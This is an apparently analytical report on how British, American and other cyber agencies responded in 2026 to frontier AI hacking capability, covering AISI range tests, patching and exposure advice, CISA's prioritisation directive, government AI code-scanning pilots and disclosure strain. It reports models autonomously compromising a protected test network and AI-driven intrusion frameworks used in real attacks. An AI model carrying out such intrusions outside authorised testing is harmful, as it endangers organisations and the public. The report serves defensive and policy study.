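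This time British officials were reacting to a government test instead of a company's announcement, which made their claims better founded but slower to appear. According to Constantin, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, eighteen days before the results came out. OpenAI launched the model in between, so for about two weeks businesses had OpenAI's own "Critical" rating but no public government view of it.

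The claims were also stronger. In April Horne had said that the models were not finding new attacks. In December AISI reported that two models had found routes, which nobody had planted, through a well-protected network, and that it had watched them do original security research along the way. Horne's distinction is hard to maintain after that. The NCSC said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It expected that open models would likely have comparable capability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. AISI saw "no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down, Geo News reports.

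The NCSC was more explicit about the limits of its evidence than Kendall or Horne had been in April. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as saying the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency added that attacks of this kind would probably be detectable.

The NCSC acknowledged that its advice was not new, and not every part of its message became more urgent. In April Horne had said that the time for applying critical patches was "coming down to minutes", but in December the NCSC asked for patching within hours. Security teams are more likely to try to meet this target because it is more realistic.

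AISI and the NCSC divided the work sensibly: AISI explained what the models had done, and the NCSC explained what organisations should do about it. The NCSC helped review the design of the range, so its support isn't an independent check on the test. Narayan's comments show the risk of involving a politician. He told Sky that defence was getting harder because "AI is improving AI". That may well be true, but Zero Energy didn't test it, and a viewer could easily have thought it did.

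| Date (2026) | Who | Model named? | Main claim | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April | UK technology secretary | Mythos | AI can do hacking work that used to need rare skill | Discuss cyber risk at board level and adopt basic protections |
| 22 April | Head of the NCSC, in an interview | Mythos | AI exposes existing weaknesses and is not yet a national security threat | Install updates much faster |
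| 23 April | New Zealand's NCSC | Mythos Preview | Anthropic says its model can find zero-days and exploit them | Review security controls |
| 28 April | California's CAL-CSIC | Claude Mythos | Public bodies may have less time to patch | Secure accounts now and shorten patching times |
| June | Five Eyes agency heads | Frontier models in general | AI will transform attack and defence within months | Treat cyber security as a core business risk |
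| 1 December | AISI and the NCSC | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, by AISI | Models can take over a well-protected test network unaided | Reassess cyber risk and expose fewer systems to the internet |

### Do agencies advertise the models they warn about?

A government warning that names a product and calls it uniquely powerful is valuable publicity for its developer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in people believing its claims about Mythos Preview, and most readers will not notice whether an agency attributed those claims to the company.

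Independent testing helps with this. Kendall could rely on AISI instead of Anthropic, and AISI published the model's failures along with its successes. But people tend to stretch a confirmation beyond what the testers checked. Manthorpe says Anthropic's announcement was about finding vulnerabilities, then writes that AISI "independently confirmed" the company's assessment. AISI had tested the model on puzzles and simulated networks. It had not checked the thousands of zero-days in real software that made the headlines, and Epoch AI later found the evidence for those weaker than for the rest of Anthropic's case. AISI could have prevented some of this confusion by listing the company's main claims and marking the ones it had not examined.

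A similar problem came up in December, when AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate its own models "Critical". That rating is a warning, but security customers can also take it as evidence that the models are very good. AISI depends on developers for access, so a sceptic could wonder whether it has a reason to please them. There is no sign that it bent its results, and it published the costs, the number of runs and its own mistake in setting up the range, which outsiders can check. New Zealand's NCSC and CAL-CSIC had no such results to publish, and agencies in their position can protect themselves only by attributing claims carefully.

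### Warning fatigue

The British government gave organisations much the same advice about AI and hacking in March, April, June, November and December. A security manager who cancelled other work in April to prepare for a wave of attacks would still have been waiting for it in September, and might reasonably have ignored the next warning.

Useful warnings will often look like false alarms. Suppose a company can bring forward a round of patching for £20,000, a break-in would cost it £1 million, and the patching cuts the chance of a break-in from 3 per cent to zero. The patching is worth doing because it avoids an average loss of £30,000. But out of 100 companies that follow the advice, about 97 would have been fine without it, and no company can tell whether it was one of them. An agency that waited until a break-in at a typical company was likely would give its warning far too late.

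The patches may also partly explain the quiet summer, though nobody has shown this. The quiet had ended by November, when the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Geo News mentions separate ones on the Canadian government and a British government department.

This defends the decision to warn, but not the way the agencies did it. The Five Eyes statement gave readers no event to watch for, so they couldn't tell in September whether it had been wrong or merely early. The December post is easier to check because it reports a specific result and gives a rough date for when open models will catch up. Agencies could also reduce fatigue by saying plainly what is new since the last warning, especially when the advice is the same. It is unknown whether British companies are tired of these warnings. To find out, the NCSC would need to measure how quickly they patch after each one.

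### Reassuring too soon

Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was not a national security threat, which is open to the opposite complaint, that it was too reassuring. Less than two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, and the NCSC signed a statement that the transformation was months away. A finance director who wanted to put off replacing old equipment could have quoted Horne to justify the delay.

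Horne did qualify his statement with "at present", and in the same interview he asked for ten times more urgency. The attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn used no new kinds of weakness, roughly as he had predicted. Officials also need to be able to say that a threat is limited when they believe it is, because if the NCSC called every new model a national emergency, nobody could tell from its statements which ones really were.

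But Horne made a broad judgement about the threat from evidence that was two weeks old, and his reason depended on what models could do that month. The NCSC's December caveat was much narrower. It covered what one test had failed to prove, so later models can't make it untrue. Horne could have kept his reassurance and added what would change his mind, such as criminals getting a model as good as Mythos Preview. A board could then have asked in June, when Claude Fable 5 went on sale, whether his April judgement still applied.

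## The advice given to organisations

The agencies' warnings grew more urgent during 2026, but the measures they recommended to organisations hardly changed. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, written for Northern Ireland, condenses the NCSC's publications into five measures: expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with old technology, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. New Zealand's NCSC also wants organisations to know what is in their suppliers' software, and CISA wants them to watch their networks for signs of an intruder. None of these measures is specific to AI. Over the year, the agencies mainly changed how fast they wanted the work done and how much they assumed would go wrong despite it.

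### How each measure helps

If a company disconnects a system from the internet, outsiders can't exploit a flaw in it until they get into the network some other way. This protects even against flaws that nobody has found yet, so it is useful when AI models can find zero-days. New Zealand's NCSC tells defenders to list what they own, work out what can be reached from the internet, and ask whether it needs to be. It is most concerned about administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology. If a system has to stay online, the agency recommends "compensating controls", which are extra barriers that make up for a weakness the owner can't remove.

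Patching removes a known flaw, but organisations have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can learn from a published patch that the flaw exists and roughly where to look, so machines without the patch are in more danger after its release than before.

Patching doesn't stop intruders who log in with a stolen password, so the agencies also advise organisations to control access. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends the "phishing-resistant" kind, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine website, so that a fake site has no code to steal. CISA also recommends "least privilege", which means giving each account only the permissions its job requires, and dividing the network into segments so that an intruder in one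 part can't easily reach the rest. AISI's Zero Energy range also had a divided network, and two models still took it over, so these barriers may only slow a strong attacker down, though the delay is still very useful if someone is monitoring the network.

Defenders need logs to monitor their systems. CISA tells organisations to copy these logs to a separate, protected system, because an intruder who controls a machine can delete the logs stored on it. Defenders should look for sudden bursts of activity, security tools that have stopped running, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. An automated attacker's speed makes it easier to detect, since few employees attempt hundreds of actions in a minute.

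Organisations also run a lot of software they don't know about, because the products they buy contain components written by other people. A software bill of materials lists those components. When somebody announces a flaw in a component, a company with these lists can search them instead of asking every supplier. New Zealand's NCSC expects people to use AI heavily on open-source software in particular, since anyone can read its code. It also warns that malware has already compromised major open-source packages. This creates a trade-off with fast patching, because the organisations that patch fastest will be the first to install an update if it contains malicious code.

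Rehearsing recovery limits the damage from any attack, though it doesn't prevent one. A company that practises restoring its systems may discover that a backup is incomplete, or that its emergency phone list is stored on one of the systems it needs to restore. According to Witts, Paul Chichester of the NCSC told a conference in June that he always answers "exercising" when people ask him for the one thing to do.

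### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 200 internet-facing systems, all running a program whose maker has just released a patch. A working exploit appears 1 day after the release, and the company patches all the systems 14 days after it. Each system is therefore open to attack for 13 days, or 2,600 system-days in total. If the company had only 40 systems online and patched them after 3 days, each would be open for 2 days, and the total would be 80 system-days.

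The general formula multiplies the number of exposed systems by the gap between exploit and patch. The second column of figures below assumes attackers had the exploit 30 days before the patch came out, as they can with a zero-day.

| Invented company | Exploit 1 day after the patch | Exploit 30 days before the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 systems, patched in 14 days | 2,600 system-days | 8,800 system-days |
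| 200 systems, patched in 3 days | 400 | 6,600 |
| 40 systems, patched in 14 days | 520 | 1,760 |
| 40 systems, patched in 3 days | 80 | 1,320 |

Faster patching does slightly more good than removing systems from the internet when a flaw becomes known at the same time as its patch. For a zero-day, patching in 3 days instead of 14 cuts the total by only a quarter, while removing 160 systems cuts it by 80 per cent. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made a similar point in the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. He argued that faster patching is not enough, and that organisations also need to reduce what they expose and make better decisions about how they build their networks.

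The formula also shows why AI makes the company's long-standing 14-day patching routine more dangerous. If exploits took 20 days to appear, the company would never be open to attack through this flaw. When they appear after 1 day, the same routine leaves 2,600 system-days of exposure.

System-days measure attackers' opportunity, but the number of break-ins may not be proportional to it. If attackers can try every exposed system within hours of having an exploit, a system open for 2 days is about as likely to be hit as one open for 13. Fast patching then helps much less unless it finishes before the exploit appears. This is probably the strongest argument for the NCSC's request in December that organisations patch within hours.

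### The patch wave

The NCSC published its main spring guidance, *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), on 1 May. In it, Whitehouse wrote that every organisation has "technical debt", a backlog of technical problems that builds up when people put short-term gains ahead of building resilient products. He wrote that skilled people with AI tools could now exploit that debt at scale, and he expected software makers to respond with a rush of updates for flaws that had been there for years. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, discoveries that would once have taken years could take much less time with AI.

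A wave of patches is harder to deal with than the same number spread over a decade. If a security team can test and install 100 patches a week but receives 150, its backlog grows by 50 every week. After two months, roughly 400 flaws are waiting to be patched, and attackers can read about all of them. The team can either automate the work or choose which patches to delay.

The NCSC advised organisations to update the devices at the edge of their networks first, then work inwards to cloud services and their own machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. It also advised them to turn on automatic updates, including "hot patching", which updates a program without restarting it. On the same day, the NCSC republished its general guidance on managing vulnerabilities, whose principles begin with "update by default", SQ Magazine reports.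 Under this principle, organisations install updates unless they have a reason not to. The NCSC also warned that some old technology may no longer be worth keeping if nobody can secure it.

Part of the advice was for software makers. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC asked them for "memory safety", meaning ways of writing programs that prevent a common family of memory-handling errors. It also asked for containment technologies such as CHERI, a processor design that restricts which parts of memory each piece of code can use. These measures would reduce the number of exploitable flaws in new software, but they take years, and they don't help a hospital with the software it already owns.

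The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, also told organisations to patch promptly and reduce their exposure. It added that defenders could no longer count on attackers being many months behind the best models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. This is a reason to prepare before the wave of patches arrives, because an organisation needs months to list its systems and set up automatic updates, and it might not have that long once criminals can get a dangerous model.

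The forecast was right about the patches. Martin reports that Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update.

### CISA's directive of 10 June

A team that can't install every patch at once needs a rule for which to install first. Many organisations have used CVSS, which scores the severity of vulnerabilities. But a severe flaw on an isolated machine may matter less than a moderate one on a public website that criminals are already attacking. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA stopped requiring federal civilian agencies to prioritise patches by CVSS score, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026).

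CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces the score with four questions, each with two possible answers. Is the system publicly exposed? Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used? Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it? Does the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers.

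| What an attacker can do | In catalogue, exposed | In catalogue, not exposed | Not in catalogue, exposed | Not in catalogue, not exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automate the attack and gain total control | 3 days, plus check | 3 days, plus check | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automate the attack and gain partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Gain total control, but not automate the attack | 3 days, plus check | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
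| Gain partial control, and not automate the attack | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

In the "check", the agency looks for forensic signs that somebody has already broken in, since patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Under CISA's accompanying guidance, as reported by Inside Privacy, the agency should decide within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue whether the flaw needs this treatment. During the first day, it should save evidence that would be lost when a machine is switched off, and only then install the patch. It should have a report on its findings within three days.

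An agency can also get more time to fix a flaw by taking the affected system off the internet. This extends the deadline for six of the eight kinds of flaw on exposed systems, in one case from 3 days to 60. The deadline doesn't change for a flaw that is already in the catalogue, can be exploited automatically and gives attackers total control. CISA is probably right to make that exception, because an intruder already inside the network could use such a flaw to spread quickly.

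CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every catalogued vulnerability, but each agency must determine for itself whether a system is exposed. An agency that has forgotten about an old server won't set a deadline for it. The directive therefore also requires agencies to identify and label all their internet-facing assets and to confirm the list of exposed addresses every quarter, according to CISA.

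If AI models learn to carry out attacks that used to need a human expert, the answer to the question about automation should change from no to yes for many flaws. That shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. So the directive can adapt to better models without CISA rewriting it, as long as CISA keeps its published answers up to date. But if most answers became yes, agencies would face far more three-day deadlines, and the directive would no longer help much in deciding what could wait.

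The four questions also apply only to flaws that somebody has identified and listed. They set no deadline for a zero-day that its finder is keeping secret, and a deadline is little use before a patch exists. In both cases, organisations have to rely on their other defences.

### Assuming that somebody will get in

In June, eight days after CISA's directive, New Zealand's NCSC published guidance for the people who run networks. The agency told organisations to plan for their controls failing and to assume that attackers will compromise them, because AI leaves less time to patch new flaws and zero-days may be hard to prevent or even detect. Its April guidance had mostly given senior leaders questions to ask about their controls.

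An organisation that expects some attacks to succeed has to spend money on alarms, barriers inside its network and working backups, as well as on prevention. New Zealand's NCSC still advised organisations to do the preventive work, and it warned those using AI to look for flaws in their own code to limit what the model can access. Using AI this way may also expose their source code to the company that runs the model.

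By late November the agencies were responding to attacks that had already happened. The NCSC and CISA both wrote about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI models to carry out stages of an intrusion. Some of these tools were originally built for authorised security tests. In its 30 November alert, CISA reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations in the United States.

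CISA's list of actions begins with exposure, patching and access, much as the NCSC's did in May, but its advice on what to do during an attack is more distinctive. It says management should approve and test containment actions beforehand, such as disconnecting a server, and organisations should name the people authorised to carry them out. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights this advance authorisation. Without it, an engineer who notices an intruder at night may spend an hour trying to reach a director for permission to disconnect a payment system, giving an automated attacker time to do a lot. The actions need testing because an untested shutdown might cause as much disruption as the attack.

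The FBI followed on 1 December with Countershift, a six-step approach to strengthening resilience and reporting intrusions faster. On the same day, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies. The shortest deadline in CISA's June directive was three days, and the longest for an exposed system was 60 days. The 60-day deadline isn't directly comparable with the NCSC's advice, because it is a legal maximum covering minor flaws, while the advice is about the systems most at risk.

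### What the incident figures show

The agencies justify this advice by arguing that most attackers still get in by familiar routes. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures from the NCSC's annual review for the year to 31 August 2026. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks. Of these, 337 (about 18 per cent) needed its support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant, or roughly three every two weeks.

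For large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with the exploitation of a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or the exploitation of a remote service. The agencies' advice covers all four. Reducing exposure helps protect applications and remote services, and strong access controls help against phishing and account misuse.

The figure is good evidence of where attackers get in, and so of where defenders should work, but weaker evidence that doing the basics would have stopped them. The category of exploiting a public-facing application includes both zero-day attacks on public websites and attacks through flaws that the owner should have patched two years earlier, and a patch would have stopped only the second kind. The combined figure also doesn't show how the incidents divide among the four routes, so a company can't use it to decide between buying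 security keys and hiring somebody to install updates.

The four categories are also so broad that AI could transform hacking without changing the percentage much. If models found a thousand new zero-days in websites and criminals used them all, the resulting incidents would still fall into one of these categories, so the number of nationally significant incidents might rise sharply while the share stayed near 88 per cent.

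Another limitation is that the year ended in August, before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC noticed from September. The agency's November post is better evidence about those attacks. The agency found no new weaknesses and, according to Martin, judged that the tools gave the attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. This is fairly strong evidence that the basics work against the criminals of autumn 2026 and their cheap models, but it doesn't show that they would stop somebody with a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

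To measure how much protection the basics give, the NCSC would have to compare organisations that follow its advice with similar ones that don't. Incident reports can't provide that comparison, because they leave out the organisations where an attack failed or never came.

### Is the advice just old?

Most of this advice was familiar to security managers before 2026, as the agencies admit. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that, according to CISA, the new tools don't change which protections a company needs but make it more urgent to have them. CISA explains in its alert that attackers use the same techniques and target the same flaws as before, but can now attack more organisations and try more routes into each.

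Several security executives agreed in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said, "We cannot layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation." His company sells access-control tools, so he stands to gain from this view, but the incident figures support it.

The reply is right that old advice can become more valuable when attackers speed up, as the invented company's 14-day routine shows. But a company that has ignored the same advice for ten years probably knows it already. It may lack staff or depend on a machine that has to keep running, and repeating the advice more urgently won't fix either problem.

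The advice may also be incomplete. In the Zero Energy test, models got through a network with much of it in place. Once open models reach a similar level, a company that has done the basics will also need someone who can notice an intruder and act quickly. The newer guidance on detection and advance authorisation is therefore more important than its place near the end of CISA's list suggests.

### Systems that nobody can patch in hours

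A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a faulty update to a water treatment plant's controls could be more dangerous than the flaw it fixes. The NCSC's "update by default" rule makes an exception for safety-critical systems. Chichester said in June, "We can't patch everything," and he thinks organisations will have to rely more on network design for protection. CISA tells organisations that can't patch a system promptly to consider removing it or adding compensating controls.

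Isolation is a reasonable answer for industrial systems. A controller that nobody can patch for a year is much safer if the internet can't reach it and a barrier separates it from the office network. The owner still has to pay to redesign the network, but only once, whereas patching is a continual task.

Small organisations have a different problem, which is a shortage of staff. Harry Thomas of Frenos, an industrial security company, described to Zurier someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens said that a rural hospital may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. A rehearsed plan would help both, but only if someone is available to follow it when an alert arrives.

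The agencies' most useful advice for small organisations is probably to turn on automatic updates, which need little expertise after that. The agencies also reduce the work by accepting that some patches can wait. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* advises organisations to list what they own and set priorities by risk, since "Not every vulnerability requires immediate action." This is more helpful to a company with one part-time IT worker than a general demand for speed.

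Neither measure provides staff to monitor systems overnight. Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, along with regional teams that can help during an attack. Thomas also wants faster, more specific alerts. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he said, a fourth should hear about it in time to act. The NCSC already does some of this through its Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August. CISA would find it harder to expand such help after its staff cuts.

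### Advice without compulsion

Most organisations don't have to follow any of this advice. Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals, that the agency publishes its directives partly so that organisations it can't compel can use them as best practice.

There is little evidence on whether organisations follow the advice, and most of it is discouraging. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by the security company Tenable, found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38 per cent. They were already doing worse when the agencies began asking them to speed up in 2026. The decline came before that guidance, so it doesn't show that organisations ignored it. The Northern Irish and Manx centres have passed on the NCSC's advice, which shows that other agencies agree with it but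 not that organisations follow it.

CISA's directive will soon test whether compulsion works better. Agencies had 180 days to prepare and must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026. The results will need careful reading. Mascellino reports that Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs asked who, given the cuts to CISA, would make sure that agencies carry out real risk assessments instead of ticking boxes. The previous directive also carried no penalties, so the requirements may be less binding than they sound.

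Advice can gain some force without a new law. The directive tells federal agencies to review their contracts, so its deadlines may become contract terms for private contractors. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that some organisations may dislike the warnings because they may later have to answer for how they responded. A company that left a flaw open for months after an official alert will find it harder to convince a regulator, an insurer or a court that nobody could have expected the attack.

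That pressure works best on companies that could act but would rather not. A penalty doesn't help a small utility that can't afford an engineer, and might take away money it needs to hire one. There is a good case for setting large companies and software suppliers binding deadlines like CISA's, with the same allowance for low-risk flaws. Small operators of essential services need help first, because they can't follow an order to respond within hours if nobody is on duty to receive it.

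## Finding flaws with the models and getting them fixed

A cyber agency can only advise a water company to repair its systems, but it can look for flaws in the government's own software and press departments to fix them. Britain and the United States both began doing this with frontier models in 2026.

### The British pilots

A partnership between the NCSC and the technology department ran the first British pilot as a month of weekly in-person sessions. Staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search code the government had already made public, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Specialists from the NCSC and AISI worked with them.

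The teams built their own tools. One team passed each repository (the store of a program's code and its history) through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the conclusions of the one before. A person then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran ordinary scanning software first, then had models follow up the leads and work out whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious one.

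The pilot produced 407 findings. The worst could have let outsiders get past a login, see private data or run their own code on a government system. The teams spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Wages for the people who built the tools, checked the results and made the repairs are not included and probably cost far more.

Departments already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had other protections in place against them. However, the code that departments keep private may well be worse, because published code goes through a lot of scrutiny before its release. The organisers planned to include private code in a second phase.

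Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, that by October two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments. That is about two and a half per repository. If the total includes the first pilot's 407 findings, the second pilot added 945.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, described the vulnerabilities as "potential". Narayan's statement left that word out, although a potential vulnerability may prove impossible to exploit. "Addressed" is also vague, since it could mean that a department installed a patch or added some other barrier.

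The government says that departments fixed all the critical flaws and that it found no evidence of anyone exploiting any of the flaws, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). But the government hasn't published a breakdown by severity or department, so we don't know how many of the 1,352 flaws were critical. It could also have missed exploitation where departments kept poor records, and an old system may keep hardly any.

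Judging whether the pilots succeeded would also require knowing how many false alarms there were, how long repairs took, and how many of the flaws an ordinary scanner would have found. The organisers did publish a comparison of models, concluding that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview also found that the model's advantage was clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws. This is good news for departments without access to a restricted model, but it also means attackers can find flaws without one.

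The government has since put another £24 million into the programme, which Chapman calls Project Dromos. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller exercise, in which AISI spent two weeks searching its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes.

### Should government code stay public?

Because the British government publishes its code unless there is a good reason not to, departments in the pilots could send public code to an American AI company with little extra review. But an attacker can run the same search on that code.

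NHS England, which runs England's health service, removed public access to some of its code after receiving reports of flaws through Project Glasswing. Government guidance then reaffirmed that code should be open by default and said that closing it was not an acceptable substitute for good security, according to *Open by Default After AI* by OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security. OpenSSF thinks NHS England was wrong. It has an obvious stake in keeping code open, but its case is fairly strong. Anyone could have copied the code while it was public, and closing it also shuts out people who would report flaws for free. Closing a repository for a few days to repair a serious flaw is easier to defend.

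### Cyber Shield

In July the NCSC published a plan for Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. Each organisation would control the "red" agents that probe its systems and the "blue" agents that defend them. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, had announced the idea in a lecture on 27 May, according to SecurityWeek.

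Futurescot lists the six capabilities that the system would need:

- scanning of important British networks and web domains, to see what they expose
- automatic measures on a national scale, such as blocking malicious domains
- detection and response that organisations coordinate by sharing information in real time
- red and blue agents that find and deal with vulnerabilities
- agents that stay under each organisation's control but can cooperate with one another
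- AI that owners can trust to change live systems safely.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the NCSC already has some automated scanning, but that fully autonomous repair does not exist. The NCSC said parts of the Cyber Shield plan would need significant progress in research, and it invited companies and universities to help. It set no timetable, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that Keast-Butler spoke of having the system operational within five years.

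Autonomous repair is difficult partly because it has to be extremely reliable. If agents made 100,000 changes a year to live systems and got 99.9 per cent of them right, they would still make 100 bad changes, some perhaps in hospitals or power stations. A shared system would also be an attractive target, because whoever took it over might be able to change many organisations' networks at once. Leaving control with each organisation reduces that danger but makes the system slower and more complicated.

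*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Chancellor set aside £130 million for AI cyber defence. Even so, Cyber Shield won't help much against the next wave of attacks, because the NCSC expects open models to roughly match GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, and five years from Keast-Butler's lecture is 2031.

### Mythos on American federal code

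CISA began using Mythos soon after it got full access in June. In July, Reuters cited three sources who said CISA was running the model on federal code (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*). CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also simulates attacks on federal agencies, is doing the work. Two of the sources said the search had already found a large number of vulnerabilities (Paubox, *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*).

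The number of flaws, their severity and the agencies affected are not public, and neither CISA nor Anthropic commented. CISA has a reason to withhold details, since a list of federal agencies with serious unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But it could publish totals once the flaws are fixed, as the British government did.

Totals from different governments are hard to compare. The Canadian province of Alberta said its AI agents had scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours and identified 185 vulnerable systems (Asokan, 2026, *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*). A vulnerable system might contain one flaw or a hundred, so it is unclear whether Alberta found more flaws than the British pilots did.

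### How coordinated disclosure works

A department can repair code it wrote itself, but government systems also contain a lot of software from companies and volunteers. When a model finds a flaw in that software, someone has to tell the maker without telling attackers. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and everyone waits until a patch is ready before publishing it.

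1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the software's maker, often with a date on which the finder will publish regardless. Ninety days is a common limit, which Google's Project Zero team made popular.
2. The maker reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and works out which versions have it.
3. An agency or another coordinator may step in, usually because the maker hasn't replied or because many companies use the same component. It finds the right people and gets them to agree on a date. CISA does this in the United States, and the NCSC takes reports of flaws in British government services.
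4. The maker writes a patch and tests that it doesn't break anything.
5. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, and the flaw gets a reference number so that everyone can tell which one they are talking about. The finder often holds back the technical details for longer to give people time to install the patch.

The publication date gives makers time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and it also pressures them to do so. Without it, some makers would leave flaws unrepaired for years, because customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about.

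### Where the flood of reports causes trouble

This process developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks or months. AI has quickly increased the number of flaws found. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, mentions an AI agent that found and patched one flaw in the SQLite database during a 2024 competition, and a Berkeley team that found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025. A year later, Anthropic had found thousands with Mythos Preview, nearly all still unpatched.

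The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that AI agents flag possible flaws far faster than people can confirm them. If those who submit the reports don't check them first, the software's developers have to, and some very important software is developed by a few volunteers. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, ended its cash rewards for reported flaws after a stream of worthless reports, many written with AI.

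Good reports can overwhelm a small project too. Suppose volunteers can repair 5 flaws a month and receive 60 genuine reports at once. By a 90-day deadline, they will have repaired 15. The finder can then publish the other 45 without patches, which helps attackers, or keep extending the deadline, which removes the pressure to repair anything. The finder would do better to send the reports in order of severity, with a proposed patch for each. The maintainers would still have to review those patches, since a bad one can introduce a new flaw.

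Flaws also become harder to keep secret. Suppose 20 other teams are searching the same program with similar models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one team finds it is about 64 per cent. Some of those teams may be criminals, so an embargo that once protected users can end up mainly helping attackers who already know about the flaw.

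That is a good argument for shorter deadlines. But a shorter deadline makes the queue worse for the volunteers, and neither the finder nor the maker can do anything about owners who don't install patches.

Agencies could help most as coordinators, by merging duplicate reports, finding engineers for small projects and telling operators of critical systems which patches are coming. This work takes people, and CISA is short-staffed after its cuts. In April the president was proposing to cut up to another $707 million from its budget, according to Axios.

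### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and by common estimates about 70 per cent of websites use it. In October 2026, security researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP itself rather than in individual websites, and could let an attacker take control of a server without a password.

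The PHP team announced that it would release emergency patches at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. An announcement like this gives administrators time to prepare, but it also alerts attackers to the existence of flaws. News of the flaws spread before the patches were released, and by Tuesday people around the world were alarmed. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes bloggers who were passing on rumours that exploits had leaked.

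Organisations without a patch could do little except reduce access to their sites. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that did so temporarily. Dozens of governments and businesses took sites offline altogether.

The alarm had some basis. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to an Amazon post that Tsai quotes. The attempt targeted one of the decoy systems Amazon runs to attract attackers. The attacker may have learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently.

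The agencies had no known part in finding or fixing the flaws. They mainly told people to install the patches and, in the United States, ordered some to do so. On 21 October, the NSA (2026) told organisations to list everything they had that relied on PHP, patch it, keep more detailed logs, replace versions too old to patch, and take offline anything they couldn't update promptly. It also said it was looking for hostile groups that might use the flaws, and thought such groups were "likely to weaponize" them.

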